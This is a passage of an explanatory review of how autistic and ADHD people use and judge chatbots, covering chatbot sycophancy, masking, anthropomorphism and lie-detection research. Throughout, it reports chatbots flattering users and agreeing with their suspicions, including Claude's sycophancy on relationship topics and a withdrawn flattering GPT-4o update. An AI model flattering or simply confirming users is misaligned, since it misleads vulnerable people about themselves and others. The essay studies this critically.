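An autistic Reddit user called ChatGPT a "Human to Autist" translator. Translation was also the most common type of benefit that Ma and colleagues labeled, accounting for 86 of their 239 benefit labels. These are counts of labels, so they don't show how many people described chatbots this way.

Some users ask a chatbot what a message meant or why someone acted as they did. One, who had always found other people's reasons hard to understand, said that ChatGPT explained why people do things the user never would. Others write a blunt draft and ask for a politer one. An autistic worker wanted to tell a colleague that three messages in a week had produced only a vague promise of "later", while the people relying on the system were furious. In ChatGPT's version, the worker calmly said that their part of the system was working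 and asked the colleague to take the lead on fixing the problem.

Users who think of a chatbot as a translator trust it to know the unwritten rules. That trust is reasonable up to a point, since a language model has learned from a lot of text by people who follow those rules. The chatbot may be all these users need for routine emails.

Interpreting other people's messages is harder. A human interpreter can hear the speaker's voice and ask what a phrase meant, but a chatbot has only a few lines of text. It doesn't know the history between the two people, so its explanation of why a manager wrote "fine, do it your way" is a guess. The user may not realize this because the chatbot sounds as confident as it does when defining a word. A question like "is she being sarcastic?" also reveals what the user suspects, and a model inclined to agree may confirm it. No study of autistic users has measured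 how often this happens.

When people use chatbots for writing, the danger is almost the reverse of flattery, because a chatbot that softens every draft implies that the user's own way of speaking is wrong. Twelve of the 23 people Giri and colleagues interviewed described AI as a tool for masking, because it gave them neurotypical-sounding text that hid how they normally communicate. One doubted that it was a good mask, since its prose can sound robotic. Interviewees' concerns included the stereotype that autistic people sound like robots, which such text could reinforce.

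One user quoted by Ma's team relied on ChatGPT more and more because it got good results, until they could not send an email without it. They came to feel that algorithms were "interacting with people through me", and called this the "ultimate masking". In the Reddit study, the most common complaint about chatbots in the autism communities was the loss of a personal voice. Some posters edited the chatbot's draft until it sounded like them again.

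The word "translator" also makes the arrangement seem more even than it is. A translator between French and German helps both speakers, but here the autistic person usually does all the adapting. *NeuroBridge* criticises most communication tools of this kind for encouraging autistic people to adjust to the majority's norms. An autistic person may still want help making an email more polite, especially when writing to their boss.

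### A mind that works like one's own

Some autistic users see a likeness between themselves and the chatbot. "Either ChatGPT is autistic or I am really AI", one said. Another wrote that for some autistic minds it was "the first place that thinks in a way we do". The chatbot's literal, orderly use of language felt familiar to them after years of talking to people who expected them to infer what was left unsaid.

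The resemblance encourages users to trust what the chatbot tells them about themselves. One user had ChatGPT write a detailed questionnaire based on the criteria in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and concluded that they were autistic "without a shadow of a doubt". Another first learned from ChatGPT that they might be autistic and received a professional diagnosis a year later.

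The second story is a success, but we can't tell how typical it is, because people whose clinicians disagreed with ChatGPT are less likely to post about it. Even the established AQ questionnaire is a poor guide for people who already have reason to think they are autistic. A questionnaire that a chatbot invents and scores for someone hoping for a particular answer deserves even less confidence.

Users can also overlook how much of the likeness comes from their own writing, since plain, literal messages may get plain, literal replies. One poster got ChatGPT to describe itself as autistic or "autism-adjacent". A poster with social anxiety understood the mirroring quite well and liked it, saying that talking to AI was like talking to another version of themselves, one that knew how to be kind.

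Other neurodivergent people have the opposite impression. A Reddit user with ADHD found ChatGPT's answers so neurotypical that it took many rounds of rewording to get something that matched their thinking. Another user blamed the training data, which mostly reflect the majority. In the survey of 200 autistic adults, the two greatest worries about using AI for help with negative self-talk were that it would misinterpret their thoughts or feelings and that it would not understand how they think. Both averaged about 3.7 out of 5, while worry about relying on it too much averaged 2.35.

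These impressions are compatible because a chatbot can write in someone's style without sharing their assumptions. Autistic participants in the workplace study liked the GPT-4 adviser's direct, structured answers, but the job coach found that the same answers were written as if the reader were neurotypical. People who are comfortable with the style may be slower to notice the assumptions.

Feeling understood matters for flattery in particular because it partly accounted for the loss of satisfaction with other people in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. An autistic person who already feels that only a chatbot thinks as they do might be affected more, but nobody has measured this. A few striking posts do not show that autistic people in general are more inclined to see a mind in a machine, but researchers have studied this with questionnaires.

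### A program built to agree

Autistic users also warn one another about sycophancy. One told a person considering ChatGPT for self-diagnosis that it "is coded to agree with you". Another called it irresponsible to rely on a chatbot for a mental health diagnosis. In the earlier Reddit study, an autistic poster worried that AI could say "exactly the right psychological thing at the exact right time", and thought this should not replace the feeling of being seen by another person.

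This is the most accurate of the five models, and it leads people to trust a chatbot's agreement less and to look for confirmation elsewhere. "Coded" is still a little misleading, since training makes agreement more likely but not automatic. Someone who takes the slogan literally could therefore dismiss the chatbot when it agrees with them for good reason. They might also assume that any disagreement must be especially reliable because it goes against the program, but chatbots can be wrong when they disagree too. The experiment by Fogg and Nass suggests that knowing about the flattery isn't enough to protect people from it.

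Ma and colleagues are more pessimistic about autistic users. They argue that autistic people are at risk because they can't tell emotional validation from factual confirmation, and that people who interpret language literally may accept a chatbot's agreement as fact. Of their 50 labels for risks, 18 concerned the reinforcement of delusional thinking. But their data can't establish that autistic people have this difficulty, because they had no non-autistic comparison group and didn't test whether anyone could make the distinction. The quotations they publish on this risk are mostly warnings to other people, and someone who warns others not to mistake ChatGPT's agreement for a diagnosis is making that distinction.

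The posts show that some autistic people know about sycophancy, but not how many. The Reddit study, which covers posts up to January 2024, had labels for concerns about false information, overreliance and the replacement of human contact, but none for excessive agreement. The later collection runs until September 2025, well after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. Awareness may have grown in between, but the two teams searched different sites and labelled posts differently, so the difference could also come from their methods.

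### How accounts from people with ADHD differ

People in ADHD communities mostly write about using chatbots to get things done. The table gives the share of sampled entries in the Reddit study that concerned each use, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Use | Autism | ADHD | Social anxiety | Dyslexia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating with other people | 35% | 7% | 11% | 13% |
| Emotional well-being | 28% | 7% | 34% | Almost none |
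| Mental health support | 8% | 3% | 12% | Almost none |
| Learning | 7% | 12% | 5% | 20% |
| Work and productivity | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |

Posters in the ADHD and autism communities also differed in how they used chatbots for communication. In the ADHD communities, 95 per cent of the communication entries were about getting the poster's own tone and meaning across. One poster had ChatGPT check replies during heavy discussions with friends, for fear of being misunderstood. In the autism communities, about half of the communication entries concerned what other people meant or how to translate between autistic and neurotypical speech. Almost no entries in the ADHD communities concerned either.

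Typical accounts from people with ADHD suggest another way of seeing the chatbot, as an outside source of structure. One poster shared instructions for turning ChatGPT into a personal coach that asks for the day's tasks and puts the simplest first to build momentum. Another wanted an AI to set goals and call for breaks, because they found it nearly impossible to get started without outside motivation. Giri and colleagues found that people used chatbots to support working memory, for example by summarising lectures and long texts, and that this was especially valuable to those with ADHD or dyslexia.

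Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary trusts it to pick out what matters, and if they asked because they can't get through the document, they are badly placed to notice what the summary left out. ADHD posters seem aware of this kind of problem. False information made up 80 per cent of their concerns, compared with 55 per cent in the autism communities, and hardly any of them worried that chatbots would replace human contact, as some autistic posters did. Each group had no more than about 20 entries expressing concerns, so a few posts could change these figures.

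ADHD posters also turned to chatbots for help with their feelings, though less often. Half of their entries on emotional well-being were about regulating emotions. One said that ChatGPT helped with "rejection-sensitive dysphoria", a term for intense distress at real or imagined rejection, because it felt safe to vent to. Another had seen three therapists who made them feel like a "broken alien", and said ChatGPT was much better than a bad therapist. A chatbot that never criticises has an obvious appeal for someone who finds rejection so painful, and they might find criticism from a chatbot unusually hard to take.

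If people use chatbots as they describe, autistic users may receive more flattery than users with ADHD because of what they ask. Anthropic found that relationships were among the topics on which Claude was most sycophantic. A chatbot has less opportunity to take the user's side when it ranks six errands than when it explains a quarrel. It can still praise the user while helping with tasks, and congratulating someone for answering a single email may be useful encouragement. The same enthusiasm for an unrealistic business plan would do harm.

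The contrast between autism and ADHD is only approximate. The researchers sorted posts by community, so a person with both conditions counts under whichever forum they posted in. Among the autistic adults in the self-talk survey, ADHD was one of the most common additional diagnoses. Autistic users also ask for help with planning, which accounted for 58 of the 239 benefit labels in the data from Ma's team. One user with both conditions said that ChatGPT got them past the "road block" of organising and planning.

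### Who is speaking, and whether they act on it

Neurotypical people might describe chatbots in much the same way. The forum studies and interviews include no neurotypical group for comparison, but what is known about other users gives little reason to think these descriptions are unique to neurodivergent people. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the British public, found that most respondents had used a language model, that nearly three quarters of those users did so at least weekly, and that social or emotional use was "not uncommon". Some LGBTQ+ participants in *I had nobody to turn to* called chatbots "pandering", "too pro-me" and a "yes man", while others valued them as comforting and discreet listeners. Neurodivergent people may still have different reasons for their descriptions. Many people like a listener who doesn't judge, but relief at not having to mask makes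 most sense for someone who has spent years masking.

The accounts also come from a narrow group. Forum posters can write fluently and have chosen to discuss chatbots in public. Ma and colleagues note that their data probably miss non-speaking people and those with greater support needs. The researchers could not confirm that posters were autistic or rule out that a chatbot had written some of the posts. The people in Giri's interviews were mostly aged 18 to 34 and comfortable with technology. For *Rethinking Productivity with GenAI* (2025), Jamshed, Naseem and colleagues interviewed 19 neurodivergent students about why they had adopted such tools, which leaves out students who tried one and gave it up.

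People may not act on what they know about a chatbot, even if they describe it sincerely and accurately. One person Giri and colleagues interviewed knew that confiding in a chatbot put their privacy at risk, but said, "I just disregard it". Interviewees tended to set such worries aside when they were in distress. People could disregard sycophancy in the same way. Someone might warn others on Reddit that ChatGPT agrees with everyone, then ask it while upset whether a friend has treated them badly, and believe the answer.

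Records of real conversations can help to check this. For *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users*, Hall, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people and analysed 348 chat logs from 271 users of a GPT-4 careers chatbot on Mentra, an employment platform for neurodivergent people. About 60 per cent of the users were autistic. Logs like these can show whether someone questions a flattering answer or builds on it in the next message, but not what they do afterwards, such as whether they apologise to a friend. Researchers can also show people actual replies instead of asking about chatbots in general. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), 11 autistic people compared answers to the same question asked with and without a statement that the user was autistic.

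## Are autistic people more likely to see a mind in a machine?

Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that isn't human. Psychologists have often described autistic people as having trouble working out what others think and feel. On that view, they should also anthropomorphise objects less, as the psychologist Nicholas Epley and two colleagues predicted in 2007. But autistic people in online forums describe feeling sorry for the last crisp in a packet because it must be lonely. If autistic people anthropomorphise more than others, they might also be more likely to think that a chatbot means its compliments.

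### Feelings for objects

*Autistic traits and loneliness in autism are associated with increased tendencies* (Caruana, White and Remington, 2021) builds on an earlier online survey by two of the three researchers. In that survey, 87 adults who reported a professional diagnosis of autism and 263 non-autistic adults were asked whether they ever saw objects as having feelings or other human-like traits. Among those who answered, 56 per cent of the autistic group said they did, compared with 33 per cent of the non-autistic group.

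Participants also rated their agreement with 20 statements, half about their childhood and half about their life now. The two groups scored similarly on the childhood half. On the adult half, the autistic group averaged 17 points out of 60 and the non-autistic group 11, so both mostly disagreed with the statements. Women made up 86 per cent of the non-autistic group but 51 per cent of the autistic group. Since women tend to score higher on this questionnaire, the imbalance probably made the difference look smaller than it was.

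Clutterbuck, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism*, tried to replicate the result with 492 adults from the British public. They measured autistic traits with the ten-item short form of the AQ and did not recruit by diagnosis. People with more autistic traits scored higher on the 20-statement anthropomorphism questionnaire, but their answers did not fit the same pattern as those of people with fewer traits, so the same total might not mean the same thing in both groups.

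They therefore cut the questionnaire to nine statements that worked similarly in both. On this version, autistic traits accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in adult anthropomorphism. People above the usual cut-off for autistic traits no longer differed significantly from those below it. However, only 62 people were above it, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The fault casts doubt on the questionnaire scores in the original survey, but less on the 56 and 33 per cent figures, which came from simpler questions.

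Caruana and colleagues pooled 870 people from six studies in Britain and Australia. 281 of them had an autism diagnosis, although the paper calls the sample general-population. The diagnosed group scored higher on anthropomorphism than the 484 people with no psychiatric or neurological diagnosis, by 0.44 to 0.80 standard deviations depending on the part of the questionnaire. Among the autistic participants, those with more autistic traits did not anthropomorphise more.

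Across all 870 people, the correlation between autistic traits and anthropomorphism was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.20 among people without a diagnosis, and neither half of the questionnaire showed a significant correlation on its own. That last result is hard to interpret because the paper's labels seem to be mixed up. The autistic group's average total is listed as 21.7, which is lower than either of the two half-scores that should add up to it.

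The difference may also depend on the object being anthropomorphised. *Autism, pets, and the importance of seeing human* found anthropomorphism as common among autistic pet owners as among neurotypical ones. Most people talk about their pets as if they were people, so there is less room for the two groups to differ than with crisps or printers.

Autistic adults probably anthropomorphise objects more often on average. But in the original survey, 44 per cent of autistic people did not report doing so, while a third of non-autistic people did.

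### Loneliness and other explanations

One explanation is that people who lack human company look for it in things. Caruana and colleagues tested this with 90 autistic adults, most of them professionally diagnosed. Lonelier participants scored higher on the adult half of the questionnaire (a correlation of 0.24), but not significantly higher on the childhood half or overall. Because the study had no non-autistic comparison group, it can't show whether loneliness explains the difference between autistic and non-autistic people.

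Interviews with eight autistic and eight non-autistic adults, which Caruana and colleagues cite, give this explanation some support. People in both groups said that anthropomorphised objects gave them comfort and a sense of friendship, and that they worried about the objects' feelings, sometimes to the point of distress. The autistic interviewees stressed how important such objects had been when they were growing up, for easing loneliness and learning about emotions. The researchers chose only people who already anthropomorphised objects, so the interviews don't show how common this is, but they do suggest that the experience is much the same for both groups.

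*Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* (2024) tested the loneliness explanation more directly in 685 adults from the Chinese general population, 217 of whom answered questions about loneliness. Among equally lonely people, those with more autistic traits anthropomorphised more. Each extra point on the ten-point trait questionnaire was associated with about half a point more on a 16-point scale of present anthropomorphism, and loneliness accounted for about a fifth of that. The exact split is uncertain because the paper gives the remaining effect as 0.41 with a margin of error from 0.0005 to 0.18, which can't be right because 0.41 is outside that range. In another 214 adults, the link also remained after the researchers accounted for the need to belong and the fear of rejection.

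The pet study also suggests that loneliness is at most part of the explanation, since its autistic owners were lonelier than the others but no more likely to anthropomorphise.

Another possibility is that autistic people grow out of anthropomorphising more slowly. Children usually anthropomorphise more than adults, and in the original survey the two groups differed in adulthood but not in their memories of childhood. The Chinese researchers also studied 145 adolescents aged 12 to 14 and found that those with more autistic traits did not anthropomorphise more, which is consistent with a difference that appears only later. However, parents rated the adolescents' traits, while the adults rated their own. Only a study that followed the same children into adulthood could settle the question.

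Anthropomorphism might also make the world feel more predictable. For example, attributing a printer jam to spite gives a reason for something that otherwise seems random. Many autistic people struggle with uncertainty, so they may find such explanations more useful, but none of these studies tested this.

The original paradox may come from confusing how often people attribute mental states with how accurately they do it. Clutterbuck and colleagues point out that nobody can be right or wrong about which emotion a pen feels, since it has none. Someone could often attribute feelings to objects and still misjudge what other people feel. *Imagining Others' Minds* adds that the original survey did not measure theory of mind, so we don't know whether the people who personified objects also had trouble understanding other people.

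Autistic people's difficulties on theory-of-mind tests may shrink when the characters are cartoons or animals, according to *Seeing More Than Human*, a review by Atherton and Cross (2018). But Au (2021), in *Relationship between autism and mind perception of selves, others, and toy objects*, cites earlier findings that people with more autistic traits tend to see other people as less capable of thinking and acting. Those findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that they see more mind in everything.

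### Attachment to ChatGPT

No known study has measured how much of a mind diagnosed autistic adults see in a language model. Research on robots offers only a hint. The review *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* reports that some researchers expect autistic people to anthropomorphise robots less, while others disagree. When autistic and non-autistic people have rated the minds of various beings, both groups have rated robots as fairly capable of planning and remembering but hardly capable of feeling.

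The closest study of chatbots, *Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots* (Suriano, Fabio and Plebe, 2025), measured attachment and autistic traits in 286 Italians aged 18 to 35 who used ChatGPT at least once a week. Participants completed the full AQ, a short social anxiety questionnaire and a test of theory of mind. For attachment, the researchers adapted a 12-item scale about feelings for a brand by replacing the brand with ChatGPT. One item read "I feel affection for ChatGPT".

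People with more autistic traits were slightly more attached. The correlation was 0.176, so trait scores accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in attachment. In a random pair of these users, the one with more autistic traits would be the more attached about 56 times in 100. Few users of any kind were strongly attached. The average score was 1.8 per item, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

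The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether theory of mind or social anxiety explained the link. This method estimates an indirect path by multiplying two relationships. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on autistic traits scored about 0.29 standard deviations lower on theory of mind, and a person who scored one standard deviation lower on theory of mind was about 0.18 standard deviations more attached. The product is an indirect path of 0.052, or about 0.6 points on the attachment scale.

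The indirect effect through social anxiety was 0.021, too small to distinguish from zero. People with more autistic traits were considerably more anxious, but anxious people were no more attached to ChatGPT. This suggests that anxiety, an obvious alternative explanation in studies that rely on trait scores, does not explain the link between autistic traits and attachment, at least in this sample.

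The evidence for the theory-of-mind path is weaker than it looks. Because the researchers were testing many relationships, they set a strict threshold for statistical significance of 0.003. Two results narrowly missed it: the link between theory of mind and attachment (p = 0.004) and the whole indirect path (p = 0.006).

Mediation analysis also can't establish what causes what when researchers measure everything at once. The calculation assumes that autistic traits affect theory of mind, which in turn affects attachment. But people who grow attached to a chatbot might spend less time with others and get less practice at reading faces. Something the researchers did not measure could also affect both theory of mind and attachment. The analysis can provide evidence against a proposed path, as it did for anxiety, but a path that fits the data may still be wrong.

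Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. Someone clicking at random would get about 9 of the 36 theory-of-mind questions right, compared with the average of 21. They would also score well above average on attachment and somewhat above average on autistic traits. At least one participant got only 5 theory-of-mind questions right, and the paper describes no check for inattention. But carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because random clicking would also have raised anxiety scores and so linked anxiety to attachment.

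In the theory-of-mind test, participants look at photographs of people's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is feeling. Suriano and colleagues acknowledge that the test's validity is disputed, and cite both a review of the evidence and a reply to critics. A person might do badly because they don't know some of the words or find it uncomfortable to look at eyes. Because chatbots have no eyes, even a perfect test of reading eyes would be only weak evidence of how someone interprets a chatbot.

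Some of the published scores don't fit the scales either. Six anxiety items scored from 0 to 4 should give totals from 0 to 24, but the paper reports 6 to 30. This is probably harmless, since scoring the items from 1 to 5 would produce that range without changing any correlation. The attachment scores are harder to explain. Twelve items scored from 1 to 7 should give totals from 12 to 84, but the reported totals run from 9 to 70. No number of items scored that way could produce both a 9 and a 70 unless some people skipped questions.

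The sample was also narrow. The researchers sent the survey to their own WhatsApp contacts, who passed it on, and then shared it on social media. More than two thirds of participants were students. The researchers do not report whether any participants had an autism diagnosis, so the results are about autistic traits among young Italian ChatGPT users rather than autistic people.

### Sympathy is not trust

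People can be attached to a chatbot without believing that it has a mind, just as they can love a car or a brand without thinking it loves them back. Suriano and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought ChatGPT was. *Imagining Others' Minds* similarly distinguishes perceiving an object as if it had a mind from explicitly claiming that it has one. According to *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, people may sometimes respond to a chatbot automatically as if it had a mind while knowing that it doesn't.

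Believing a chatbot's compliment takes more than feeling sorry for a machine. Suppose a woman apologises to her laptop after dropping it, then asks a chatbot to read her short story. She can feel sorry for the laptop without thinking it has opinions, but to take "this is brilliant" as sincere, she has to think that the chatbot has formed an opinion of the story and is reporting it honestly.

The questionnaires measure something even further from trust. The shortened version by Clutterbuck and colleagues has only four statements about adult life. Three describe a computer, a printer or the weather as deliberately difficult, and the fourth is about keeping a computer happy so that it won't malfunction. Someone can therefore get a high score by thinking that machines are deliberately difficult, which gives little reason to expect them to believe a machine's praise.

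Seeing a mind in a chatbot could make a user more suspicious of it, because something with a mind can lie, although detecting its lies is a separate problem. A user who sees no mind in it may trust it more because they think it is impartial.

Sympathy could still affect how people respond to flattery. Someone who worries about hurting a chatbot's feelings might hesitate to contradict it or end the conversation, even if they don't believe its compliments. Some interviewees felt distress on behalf of objects, which makes this plausible, but nobody has tested it with chatbots.

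### How presentation changes the mind people see

How much of a mind people see in a chatbot depends partly on how others present it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a system's human-like design or presentation from the user's interpretation of it. Companies control only the design and presentation, but these can influence how users interpret the system.

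*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 470 American adults who had no specialist knowledge of AI. Participants watched either no video or a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, to what extent language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

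Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The video raised ratings of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15 and of cognitive ones, such as reasoning, from 4.47 to 5.00. It made no difference to ratings of bodily capacities, such as tiredness. Even after the video, most people did not think language models had much emotional life.

Seeing more of a mind in the models did not make people trust them more. The companion group rated its trust in the models' answers at 4.31 out of 7, while the group that watched the tool video rated it at 4.77. This fits the idea that people can trust a chatbot because it seems like a good tool, whether or not it seems to care.

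Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and again found that the companion video led people to attribute greater mental capacities to the models. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI system called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about three quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself (57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent across all the groups). These were factual questions, however, and a companion video might matter more when a chatbot offers personal praise, such as telling someone that they were right to leave their partner.

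Other attempts to change how people see AI have had mixed results. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 people news stories that described language models in either human-like or computational terms. The wording did not affect how much of a mind people saw in the models. A more explicit description can have an effect. In *Mental Models of Autonomy*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 people, describing an AI as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient increased the thought and emotion people attributed to it more than calling it autonomous did.

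None of these experiments compared autistic and non-autistic people. The two groups could respond differently if a general tendency to anthropomorphise carries over to chatbots, and there is some evidence that it does. In a preprint related to *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), Jacobs, Pazhoohi and a colleague report that people saw more of a mind in ChatGPT after brief exposure to it, and that the size of the increase depended on their general tendency to anthropomorphise.

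## Do strategies for reading people carry over to chatbots?

Users have to decide how far to believe a chatbot's compliments, whether or not they see a mind in it, and most of their practice at this comes from dealing with people. Suppose a woman shows her brother a plan to open a café, and he calls it brilliant. She may listen for hesitation in his voice or watch his face. She may also wonder whether he is trying to avoid an argument, since he is staying with her for a week. She will give his opinion less weight if she remembers that he called her last two ideas brilliant too, and more if he offers to put his own savings into the café, because he would lose money if he were wrong.

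People are not very good at telling truths from lies. Williams, Nicholson and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Spot a Liar?*, cite an average accuracy of 54 per cent across experiments, when guessing would give 50 per cent. People also tend to assume others are telling the truth unless something makes them doubt it. Most of the relevant research concerns lies and criminal schemes, so it applies to compliments only indirectly.

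### Rules learned in place of intuition

Some autistic adults use deliberate reasoning to work out what other people seem to pick up without trying. Psychologists call this compensation. For *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism* (2019), Livingston, Shah and Happé asked 136 adults to describe the strategies they used in social situations. Of these, 58 had an autism diagnosis, 19 identified as autistic without a diagnosis, and 59 found social situations difficult but neither had a diagnosis nor identified as autistic.

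The researchers distinguished shallow from deep compensation. A shallow strategy produces the expected behaviour without much understanding, such as laughing after the cues that usually signal a joke. A deep strategy gains that understanding in a different way. For example, some participants combined a person's gestures, expression and situation to work out what that person was thinking. One woman described "systematically storing little patterns in each person and the context" so she could refer to them later.

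Livingston, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism*, compare shallow strategies to a white stick, which helps a blind person get around obstacles, and deep ones to echolocation, which gives them a sense of the space. The researchers counted the strategies that 117 of the same participants described. Diagnosed people reported more shallow strategies than undiagnosed people did, but about as many deep ones.

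Participants said shallow strategies transferred poorly to new contexts and worked less well under stress. A chatbot is a very new context, so a fixed rule about people may fail with it, whereas the habit of looking for patterns might adapt. More than half of the diagnosed participants also found compensating tiring. One man who identified as autistic thought he could make all the right choices socially "if I could choose offline with more time to reflect". A text chat gives him that time because nobody is waiting for his answer.

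But most of these strategies are about how to behave rather than whom to believe. The researchers also advertised for people who used such strategies, so the results can't show how many autistic people use them.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

In *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012), the autistic sociologist Damian Milton describes a "double empathy problem", in which two people with very different outlooks each have trouble understanding the other. He places the problem in their interaction rather than in either person, whereas research on compensation treats it as something an autistic person has to overcome. Milton thinks the mismatch strikes non-autistic people more sharply because it is unusual for them, while for autistic people it is a common and often traumatic experience. He suggests that many autistic people understand neurotypical society better than neurotypical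 people understand them, because they have had to.

Autistic and non-autistic people may also show goodwill differently. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, non-autistic pairs get on better when they look at each other more and make more small signs of listening, such as "mm-hm", while in autistic pairs less of both predicts better rapport. Someone who takes eye contact as a sign of sincerity could therefore misjudge an honest autistic speaker.

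The best-known experimental support for Milton's idea came from a version of the game of telephone. Catherine Crompton and colleagues arranged 72 people in chains of eight, and each person retold a story to the next. Chains of only autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of only non-autistic people, but chains that alternated between the two groups lost more.

The result did not replicate in a larger test. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, using chains of six and both a fictional and a factual passage. Mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data were more probable if the type of chain made no difference than if it did, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional passage and 125 for the factual one. All-autistic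 chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, which the researchers had not predicted.

Participants also rated their rapport with the person they spoke or listened to. Ratings were highest in non-autistic chains, and no higher in autistic chains than in mixed ones. Ratings were somewhat higher when people knew whether the others in their chain were autistic.

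*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) also found no breakdown in mixed chains when people showed one another how to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. But the participants appear to be the same people, so this does not independently confirm the finding.

Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied sample may have hidden the effect, since people also differ in age, gender and ethnicity. They add that retelling a story is simpler than a real conversation, where misunderstandings can build up. Both explanations are reasonable, but they came after a large, preregistered test did not find the predicted effect. The replication still counts against the view that autistic people are simply poor communicators, because chains of autistic people passed on information about as well as the other chains.

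Psychologists disagree about how useful the concept of the double empathy problem is. Livingston, who led the research on compensation, argues in *The double empathy problem* (2024) that researchers have defined it poorly and confuse it with other ideas. Bollen and van Grunsven, in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (2025), call it an urgently needed alternative to mainstream autism research.

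Milton's theory concerns two people, so it doesn't apply directly to a chatbot, but one part of it might carry over. If autistic people get more practice at dealing with minds unlike their own, they may be slower to assume that "brilliant" from a chatbot means what they would mean by it. This is speculation, and the failed replication gives no reason to be confident about it.

### Spotting liars and criminals

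If autistic people were generally worse at noticing bad faith, they might also be worse at noticing flattery. Two studies of human bad faith seem to contradict each other.

Williams and colleagues showed people 20 video clips of students answering questions about an earlier experiment. Each student could have cheated by looking at an answer sheet while the experimenter was out of the room. Half had cheated and were lying about it. The researchers chose some students whom earlier viewers had found easy to read and others who gave misleading signs or none. In one clip, a student denied cheating, then answered "no" when the interviewer asked whether he was telling the truth, and hastily corrected himself.

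In the first experiment, 216 university students with no history of autism watched the clips. Those with more autistic traits judged the easy-to-read speakers less accurately. The correlation was −0.26, so trait scores accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

The second experiment compared 27 adults diagnosed with autism with 27 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. The researchers subtracted wrong judgements from right ones, so guessing would score zero. For the easy-to-read speakers, the autistic group scored 0.46 and the non-autistic group 0.72. If these scores are differences between the proportions of right and wrong answers, they correspond to about 73 and 86 per cent correct. For the hard-to-read speakers, both groups did about as well as guessing.

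The autistic participants had difficulty telling honest speakers from dishonest ones, but they were no more trusting than the others. They judged the speaker to be truthful 55 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent in the other group.

Michael and Brewer (2025), in *Detecting Criminal Intent in Social Interactions*, studied 102 autistic and 95 non-autistic adults, who listened to recorded scenarios as if they were taking part. In most scenarios, it gradually became clear that the other person was drawing them into a crime. The recording stopped at intervals, and participants described how they would react. The researchers coded whether each answer showed suspicion and whether the reaction was sensible.

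The autistic group was at least as suspicious as the non-autistic group at every stage of the crime scenarios, and few people in either group were suspicious of a harmless scenario. In three of the crime scenarios, people with more autistic traits became suspicious earlier. Verbal ability and theory of mind predicted how often people noticed and responded well, but an autism diagnosis did not. People who scored very low on theory of mind were slower to become suspicious, whether or not they were autistic. Such scores were uncommon but more frequent in the autistic group. HealthDay's *No Evidence Adults With Autism Are More Vulnerable to Criminals, Study Finds* (2024) reports that a few autistic participants scored below every non-autistic one.

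The studies differ in ways that could explain much of the conflict. The video clips were short, and viewers had to judge from a speaker's manner or a slip of the tongue. In the recorded scenarios, the evidence built up gradually, and much of it was in what the other person said and asked for. Autistic adults may find it harder to use fleeting signs in someone's behaviour but be just as good at noticing that a request makes no sense. The video study was also small, and its result for the easy-to-read speakers is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4 standard deviations.

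The studies also disagree about theory of mind. Williams and colleagues had expected it to explain the link between autistic traits and lie detection, but students who did better on two theory-of-mind tests were no better at spotting lies. They suggest that people who socialise less may get less practice at recognising the signs of lying. Perhaps theory of mind matters mainly when it is very poor, as in Michael and Brewer's lowest scorers, and few of the university students had that much difficulty. Williams and colleagues did not give the diagnosed group the theory-of-mind tests, so they couldn't check whether it mattered there.

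Another difference is that Williams and colleagues asked viewers outright whether each speaker was lying, a warning people don't get in everyday life. *The Brunswik Lens Model* argues that people weigh someone's truthfulness only once they suspect a lie, and that autistic adults who have difficulty with theory of mind may be less likely to suspect one. Michael and Brewer's participants had to become suspicious without such a direct question, so their study is the better guide to flattery in this respect.

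The study is still an imperfect guide to how people respond to chatbots. The criminal schemes became more obvious as the scenarios went on, whereas a chatbot's flattery may never become obvious. Participants said what they would do, without a real person pressuring them. The researchers recruited them through an online platform that relied on self-reported diagnoses. They sought people with verbal IQs of at least 85, so the results may not apply to autistic people with intellectual disabilities.

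In a third experiment, reported in *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2020), van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues had 27 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults play a treasure hunt on a small grid against a deceptive computer. In one part of the game, players couldn't see the treasure and had to guess where it was from the computer's moves. In two thirds of those rounds, the computer first moved away from the treasure to lure them into a trap.

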